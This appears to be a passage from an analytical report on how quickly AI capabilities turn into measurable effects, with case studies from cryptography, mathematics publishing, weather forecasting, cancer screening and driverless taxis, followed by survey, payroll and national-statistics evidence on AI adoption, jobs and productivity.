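Delay is a weaker explanation for the downloads, because the study compares apps of the same age. If a typical app needs a year to find its users, that was also true of apps from 2024. The newer apps must be starting more slowly, either because fewer people want them or because they are harder to find among so many others. Waiting may not help in a crowded store, because the time people have for apps doesn't grow with the number of apps.

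Downloads can also miss much of AI's benefit. A program that saves one office ten hours a week may never appear in an app store, and the study has no data on software that companies write for their own use. If AI mainly leads to the custom software that Narayanan predicts, neither releases nor downloads will capture most of its value. Following the 2025 apps for another two years would show whether they gain users later, but measuring custom software would require internal records from the companies that use it.

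## Fields where AI's effects came quickly and fields where they came slowly

In software, human review limits how much of AI's extra output reaches users. Other fields have their own limits, and the time from a new capability to a measurable effect has ranged from weeks to more than a decade.

| Case | Capability shown | Regular use | Effect measured | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK digital signatures | June 2026 | None needed | July 2026 | Anyone could run the attack |
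| Historical ciphers | September 2026 | Same month | October 2026 | Correct solutions are readable |
| Mathematics papers | Mid-2026 | By August 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Refereeing |
| Hurricane forecasts | 2023 | June 2025 | 2026 season | Waiting for storms |
| Breast-cancer screening | 2019 | From 2021, in some clinics | January 2026 | Waiting for missed cancers to appear |
| Driverless taxis | 2015 | 2020, in one city | 2025 | Proof of safety, permits and cars |

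### HAWK

A digital signature shows that a message or program comes from its stated sender. A large quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is running a competition to find replacements. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST moved HAWK and eight other candidates into a third round, which it expected to last about two years.

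HAWK disguises a very regular grid of points in a high-dimensional space, and anyone who can see through the disguise can recover the secret key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found a symmetry in the grid that nobody had exploited. This cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, and HAWK would then lose much of its appeal. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and the researcher who guided it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

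According to a timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. But Anthropic had told them about it in June, so they had known for at least four weeks.

Others could check Anthropic's claim by running the published program, which should recover a key for the smallest version in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Flawed attacks can also be quick to refute. In late June, four human researchers had proposed a much more damaging attack that relied on several unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days testing it with AI models, found that one assumption didn't hold, and published the result ten days after the original paper.

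AI may not have brought HAWK's withdrawal forward by much. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The university also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week.

Withdrawing HAWK was easy because nobody used it. Replacing a system in use takes far longer. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method of fingerprinting files, and NIST's deadline for abandoning it is the end of 2030. No attack found by AI has yet forced such a replacement. In December, Claude found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two standards that NIST has already adopted, but the standards remain secure, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026).

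### Historical ciphers

In autumn 2026, hobbyists and historians began using general-purpose AI models to read coded letters they had been unable to decode for years. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, 2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI users had solved most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

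A solution to a cipher can largely be checked from the text it produces. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated in 1949 that about 30 letters of coded text are usually enough to rule out all but one, because the wrong keys produce gibberish. More elaborate ciphers need longer texts, but a reader who knows the language can still check the result in minutes. Deciphering historical letters requires no licence, and a mistake harms no one.

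### Mathematics papers

Within months, AI's progress in mathematics changed how mathematicians publish. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, counted papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post their work before peer review. The share that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

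These figures measure disclosure, which can change faster than use. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared in June, in the middle of this period, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It asked mathematicians to disclose every AI tool they use and not to name AI systems as authors, The Next Web reports. Suppose that 10% of papers used AI in April and 40% of those disclosed it, while in August 31% used it and 80% of those disclosed it. Disclosure would have risen sixfold, from 4% to 25%, while use only tripled. The figures probably also understate use. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues but hesitate to mention it in a paper because they fear how others will judge them.

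Monthly submissions to arXiv in all subjects roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In July, the site had announced that authors who post unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). On 1 October it limited everyone to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education (2026) reports in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. The cap would have little effect if most of the growth comes from people who post only one or two papers a month.

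STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has also changed its rules. For 2027 it limits authors to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains each paper. It still received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years.

Refereeing is the new bottleneck in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, but someone still has to decide whether it is correct, new and worth reading. Computer-checked proofs can settle whether a result is correct but not whether it is worth reading, which matters more as results become easier to produce. In October the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin criticised OpenAI for releasing about 700 AI-generated papers at once, warning that this could discourage young researchers (IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist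 Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026)).

So far, the rules have changed more than the profession has. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require authors to state in detail how they used AI. An editor can introduce that requirement with an email. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely less on papers when hiring and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. That would take at least several hiring seasons, and a student who started a doctorate in September 2026 will finish around 2031.

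### Hurricane forecasting

AI's effects came slightly more slowly in weather forecasting. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a model trained on decades of weather data. It could produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than the leading conventional model. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, about a year and a half later.

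Their record is now good. Through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's newer hurricane model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days, and predicted their strength about as well, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). These results cover only part of one season, and few storms last long enough to test a five-day forecast. But a paper in Nature in August also found that DeepMind's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

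Forecasters could test AI models on past storms before relying on them, and they could see within days which models had predicted each new storm correctly. The center already compared several conventional models, so it could add an AI model without replacing any of them, and a forecaster who distrusted it could ignore it.

An extra day's warning from a better forecast saves lives only if officials order evacuations earlier and people leave. The accuracy figures don't measure whether either happens.

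### Breast-cancer screening

By 2019, researchers had found that AI could read mammograms about as accurately as the average radiologist in tests on stored images. A Swedish randomised trial began in April 2021 and had enrolled about 106,000 women by December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk images.

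Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results in 2023 had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The researchers spent most of those five years waiting, because when a radiologist misses a cancer, nobody knows until the woman has symptoms or comes back for her next screening, which may be two years later. The last women joined the study in December 2022, so the researchers needed to follow them until about the end of 2024.

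The trial also had to be huge because missed cancers are rare. Of roughly 53,000 women in each group, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. That is 12% fewer, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. Most of the improvement in the detection rate comes from the cancers found at screening, of which there were 338 with AI and 262 without:

338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%, and 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%.

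Some of the 76 additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, in which case the higher percentage overstates the benefit. Finding out would take many more years.

Some clinics began using AI to read mammograms without waiting for the trial. A group of German screening centres used it in routine work from 2021, and a Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023. Britain announced in early 2025 that it would first run its own trial with nearly 700,000 women. All three countries had access to much the same technology, but they adopted it at different times because their health services wanted different amounts of evidence.

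### Driverless taxis

In 2007 six driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through mock city streets in a contest run by the US military's research agency. In 2015 a Google car drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

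A car that can complete one trip may still be unsafe. In the United States, people drive almost 100 million miles for each road death. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

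Less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and crashes with serious injuries are rare enough that the figure is imprecise. Still, the cars appear to be considerably safer than human drivers.

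One serious accident can undo years of progress. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because the state said the company had withheld information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

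**Cheap checking** has the clearest evidence, thanks to a second discovery by Mythos Preview. The model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, at about the same cost as the HAWK attack. But the AES attack requires far too much data for anyone to run it. Mythos found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The model and the company were the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes mainly from whether a computer could test the result. (The researchers were not cryptographers, and experts might have been faster.)

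A field where errors are dangerous can still adopt AI quickly if people can use it alongside existing methods. A bad hurricane forecast can kill people, yet forecasters adopted AI quickly because they could keep using their older methods too. Radiologists can do something similar by letting AI replace one of the two people who read a scan. A taxi company can't do this profitably, because a driverless car with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. The business makes sense only once the company trusts the car to drive without a safety driver.

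Physical equipment better explains how fast a service can grow than when it starts. Hurricane models use existing satellites, and screening software reads images from existing machines. But Waymo has to buy and equip another car for every few dozen daily rides, and find somewhere to charge and clean it.

**Permission and liability** were barely an issue in the fields where AI's effects came quickly. HAWK's ten designers, for example, could withdraw it themselves. A clinic that wants to use AI needs approved software and must settle who is responsible for a missed cancer, and a taxi company needs permits that a regulator can suspend. These rules exist because mistakes are dangerous, so it is hard to say how much delay they add beyond what careful testing would have caused anyway, though the differences between Germany, Sweden and Britain suggest they add some.

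The pace also depends on who benefits from AI and who bears the burden. A mathematician gets credit for each additional paper, while unpaid referees do most of the work of checking it, so papers appear faster than anyone can read them. In a hospital, radiologists save time, but they or their employer may also get the blame for the software's mistakes.

Six cases are too few to separate these causes, since the three quickest had almost every advantage. They also can't provide an average delay, because they were chosen for being unusually quick or slow. They don't show that delays are getting shorter either. The quick cases are the most recent, but recent capabilities have only had time to produce quick effects. Any effect of a June 2026 capability that was visible by December must have taken six months or less. If the same models also made possible a better way to run a hospital, and hospitals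 need ten years to adopt it, that case won't appear in a table like the one above until 2036.

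## Surveys, payroll records and national statistics on AI's use and effects

To find out how far AI has changed a whole economy, and not just a handful of fields, researchers survey firms and workers and look for AI's effects in payroll records and national accounts. By 2026 many people used AI at work, but most used it for only a few hours a week, and its effects on jobs and productivity were still small.

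### Why estimates of AI use differ more than tenfold

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that recent estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten. The estimates depend on whom researchers ask, what they count as AI and how often someone has to use it to count as a user.

Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 18 of the small firms and 9 of the large ones use AI, a survey that counts every firm equally will find that 27% of firms use it. But those 27 firms employ 84% of all workers. If a third of their employees use AI, 28% of all workers do. If one in ten of those workers uses it every day, 2.8% of all workers are daily users. These four figures all correctly describe AI use in the same economy, though the largest is 30 times the smallest.

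Real surveys show the same spread. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting and software development. Among those whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% had used one at work at least once, but only 7% used one daily.

Estimates of AI use also depend on how surveys define AI. Yotzov and colleagues count data processing with machine learning as AI use, which some firms did long before ChatGPT. Other surveys cover only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Employees may also use AI without their employer's involvement. The law firm CMS reports that 55% of British employees use AI for work or education, while official figures show that 35% of businesses use it.

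| Who uses AI | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, in a review by the Productivity Institute | Any use in the business | 89% |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | Any current use | 69% |
| British firms, in official statistics | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| British firms, in a government telephone survey | At least one AI technology | 32% |
| Danish workers without employer support | Daily use of a chatbot | 7% |

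Repeating the same survey avoids most of these problems. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a survey by Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, found that 32% of businesses used AI, based on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April. The figure had been 16% a year earlier, according to Technopolis Group, which helped conduct the first survey. Chance can't explain a doubling in samples this large. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, found that the share using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026.

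### Many users, few hours

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two thirds used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours.

That limits how much AI can have helped them. If AI doubles someone's speed for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, they get an extra 1.5 hours' worth of work done, which raises the week's output by 1.5/40, or less than 4%.

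In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call current use "widespread but shallow". They asked a national sample of American workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they regularly did, and which of those they used generative AI for. People used it across many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers did. Use was highest in management, business and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work.

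Scores that predict which jobs AI could affect explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in their work used it more than predicted. AI's ability to do tasks in a job therefore doesn't reliably predict whether people in that job use it.

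Employers make a difference. In Denmark, 76% of workers had used a chatbot where the employer encouraged it, and 93% had where the employer also provided training and a company chatbot. Even in this last group, only 28% used one daily. (Employers may also be more likely to encourage chatbots when their staff already like them, so encouragement may not have caused the whole difference.)

Few organisations seem to have reorganised around AI. In Britain, the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and CMS reports that 10% of adopters used AI extensively, which is about 3.5% of all firms. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* reports that one in four organisations have changed how they work to make the most of AI. A technology company commissioned the research, which also found that gains shrink at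 each step from task to job to organisation to the whole economy.

Some companies are deliberately holding back on AI. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes banks that worry about hacks, or about having to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want. A better model won't remove that worry unless it is also clear who pays for its mistakes.

### Why chat logs can mislead

AI companies publish figures on what people use chatbots for, based on millions of conversations. These samples are far larger than any survey's. But when Bick and colleagues compared the companies' figures with their own survey, the four sources agreed poorly, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two.

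The main problem seems to be that the software classifying conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph of a contract, the software may record the task as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell into the category "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers have an occupation whose official task list includes that task. Most people edit as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report.

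Chat logs therefore make AI use look more concentrated than it is. The ten most common tasks account for 46–61% of use in the logs but only 22% in the survey. Researchers often use the logs to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI, and Bick and colleagues think the resulting figures are probably inaccurate.

### What executives have noticed

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. They expected more from the next three years:

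| Expected change over three years | Average |
|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment | −0.7% |

The three forecasts are consistent with each other, since producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people raises output per person by about 1.5%. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, of 2.25%. Employees in the United States expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while executives there expected it to reduce employment.

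A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. That would be useful in countries where productivity has grown slowly, but it is far less than forecasters of an intelligence explosion expect. Executives know their own firms well, but they have no special knowledge of how good AI will be in 2028. They also answered before the large advances of 2026.

The survey measured productivity as sales per employee, which can miss real gains. If AI lets an accounting firm prepare twice as many tax returns with the same staff, and competition halves the price, sales per employee stay the same and the customers get the benefit.

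### American jobs and the missing young workers

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written for the US Federal Reserve, describes AI's effects on the labour market as "small and somewhat mixed". Some studies find an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the transition is still to come.

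The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and divided occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would now be 1.10 times its old level instead of 0.89 times, and

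1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%.

That shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into the exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them.

Even if AI caused all of this, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them had exposed jobs in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those in exposed jobs is therefore about 1% of all jobs, and less if some of them found other work. Atkinson and Yamco, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reach a similar conclusion in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026). They find a link only for younger workers and think the effect on total unemployment has been slight.

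Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, but they weaken some other explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it barely changes when they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, rather than work through the tasks with it. This is their most direct evidence that AI is responsible, although it relies on chat logs.

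The end of the pandemic boom explains some of the earlier decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. That gain was gone by November 2022, but relative employment has since fallen roughly another 17 points.

Education is a more serious difficulty, because exposed jobs tend to require a degree. Adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. The right figure depends on why graduates are struggling. The adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, but it is appropriate if graduates who studied during the pandemic learned less.

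The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 points there, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data. ADP's clients in the sample are mostly larger firms, so young people may have found similar jobs at small firms outside it. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. The decline is probably real in office work, but 19% isn't a reliable figure for the whole country.

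### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of each worker's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They compared how earnings changed for chatbot users and non-users. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they already earned more before ChatGPT's release, and the gap didn't widen afterward. The data rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%.

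This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new work because of AI, such as checking its output or, for teachers, detecting homework that students hadn't written.

The one visible change was that chatbot users were more likely to move to a new occupation. Earnings grew by 12 percentage points more for those who moved than for other employed Danes, but too few moved to raise the average. People often change jobs for better pay, so chatbots may have had little to do with the raise.

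### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found falling employment among young people in exposed occupations, so the large decline in the American study and the Danish finding of almost no effect conflict less than they seem to. Unlike Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard could also check whether the decline was larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and they found that it wasn't.

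Suppose two firms each used to hire ten graduates a year for jobs exposed to AI. One encourages chatbot use and the other doesn't, and both now hire eight. Hiring for less exposed jobs stays the same. A comparison between occupations, like the American one, shows a 20% fall in hiring for exposed jobs, while a comparison between firms, like the Danish one, shows no difference.

The simplest explanation is that something other than AI reduced hiring at both firms. But AI could still be responsible if both are holding back because they expect it to do the work soon, or if the firm with chatbots took customers from the other. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that hiring cuts made in anticipation of AI would push their estimate towards zero. They think effects on competitors are small, because the firms that used chatbots didn't grow or shrink relative to the rest.

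The data also cover different periods. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used AI by chatting with it. The American data cover another 18 months, in which coding agents spread widely. But the American gap was already visible in 2024, so newer AI can't be the only reason the results differ.

A Norwegian study with data back to 2015 found effects on young workers that were too small to be statistically significant. Roberto Iacono, who co-wrote it, told Norwegian SciTech News (2026) that it was "simply too early to tell". Repeating the Danish comparison with records from 2025 and 2026 would be the best available test. If AI is now replacing junior staff, hiring should have fallen further at the firms that use it most.

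### Customer service

Customer service is one of the occupations AI should affect early, because much of the work is answering written or spoken questions. In the American payroll data, employment of young customer-service workers has fallen notably since 2022, while employment of their older colleagues has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford.

Software developers show the same split by age, as one would expect if firms hire fewer people but keep the staff they have. Suppose 30 of a call centre's 100 workers leave in a year and it hires only 28 replacements. Its staff shrinks by 2% without any dismissals, and the people who lose out are mostly newcomers.

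The timing doesn't prove that AI is the cause, since companies can also save on customer service by improving their websites or moving the work abroad. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that using chatbots had no significant effect on earnings in any of the 11 occupations they studied, including customer support.

### Productivity in the national figures

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the rise mostly reflects changes that began before generative AI spread. They think AI's effect has been small so far but expect it to become large and lasting.

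*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but that AI use explained little of the change in national productivity growth. A few industries provided most of the gains. Faster growth in an industry can have little effect on the national figure because that effect depends on the industry's size. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy raises its productivity growth by 5 percentage points, national productivity growth rises by only 0.1 points.

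Peck cites figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, in which revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. Revenue per worker may not capture gains that go to customers, but flat profit margins suggest that the firms themselves aren't benefiting much from AI.

A modest effect of AI on productivity growth could take many years to detect in the national figures. Suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and AI raises the average by 0.5 points, about what the executives expect. The standard error of the average after n years is 1/√n points, so it takes 16 years to fall to 0.25 points, half the size of the gain. A rise of 5 points would be clear in the first year.

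The national figures are therefore poor evidence against modest gains, which could stay hidden for a decade or more, but much better evidence that nothing explosive had happened to the American economy by mid-2026.

### Building AI and using AI

AI's most visible effects on the economy so far come from building it. Companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips because they expect demand for AI to keep growing. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require investment worth 3.6% of American GDP every year through 2032.

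Much of this spending doesn't add to GDP because it goes on imports. If a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and $7 billion goes on imported equipment, only $3 billion is American production. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also make shareholders richer and more willing to spend. With that included, the estimated effect was a 0.6% rise in GDP and a fall in unemployment of about 0.3 percentage points. Furman warns that a fall in share prices could undo much of this.

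None of these gains depends on AI being useful yet. Building a data centre adds to GDP that year, even if the centre later stands empty. Furman left out any productivity gain from using AI, but thinks a small one may be starting to appear "if you squint".

Building AI and using it can have opposite effects on prices. If AI makes firms more efficient, it should eventually lower their costs and prices. For now, the boom in data-centre construction has made memory chips and other equipment more expensive, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI has raised prices enough to increase overall inflation. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because of new AI features. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) says that investment in data centres also pushes up interest rates, though lower investment in housing has offset this for now. It finds no clear sign yet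 that AI is lowering prices.

The boom shows that the economy can respond quickly to AI. Within a few years of ChatGPT's release, companies were redirecting a noticeable share of national investment. But investors were responding to what they expected AI to do, and they can move money much faster than a hospital or a bank can change how it works.

### What the statistics miss

**Recent changes.** The British government finished its interviews on 21 April 2026 and published the results on 29 October. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they more than tripled between those dates. The Federal Reserve paper came out in November but relied mostly on analysis completed in June. None of these studies would capture a firm's switch to a much better agent in September 2026.

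GDP can miss AI's benefits when the output isn't sold. If someone stops paying a translator $200 and uses a free chatbot, GDP falls by $200 at first, although the person still gets a translation. GDP recovers if the translator finds other paid work. National accounts value many government services at what they cost to provide, so if a tax office uses AI to answer letters twice as fast with the same staff and budget, its measured output may not change.

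Some firms may be in the early dip of the productivity J-curve, when measured productivity falls because they are putting effort into reorganising work around a new technology. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about a quarter of new AI-related tasks involved fitting chatbots into the workplace.

These gaps could mean that the figures miss real benefits, but they aren't evidence that those benefits exist. They also become a less convincing explanation for missing benefits if AI's effects grow, because ordinary statistics would record a large increase in the production of cars, houses and medical care.

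### Signs that the lag is ending

More firms saying that they use AI would add little, since most large ones already do. Changes in these figures would be more informative:

| Figure | Latest value | Sign of larger effects |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week | A day or more a week |
| Organisations that have changed how they work | One in four | A clear majority |
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | Fewer than half |
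| Productivity by industry | Gains in a few industries | Broad gains, largest where AI use grew most |
| Hiring at firms that use AI and firms that don't | No difference in Denmark by 2024 | A clear and growing difference |

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and any one of these figures could mislead. National productivity often rises in a recession, for example, because firms lay off their least productive workers. Faster growth after a lag can also be temporary. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the late 1990s, years after firms began buying computers, but slowed again about a decade later. Fortune (2026) reports that a research brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compares AI today with the internet just before that boom.

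The most convincing sign would be productivity rising soon after firms reorganise around AI, and rising most in the industries that reorganise most thoroughly. A recession or a construction boom would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The executives forecast a 1.4% productivity gain by about the end of 2028, so if a repeat survey in 2027 finds that firms have already gained that much, AI's effects are arriving faster than the executives expected.
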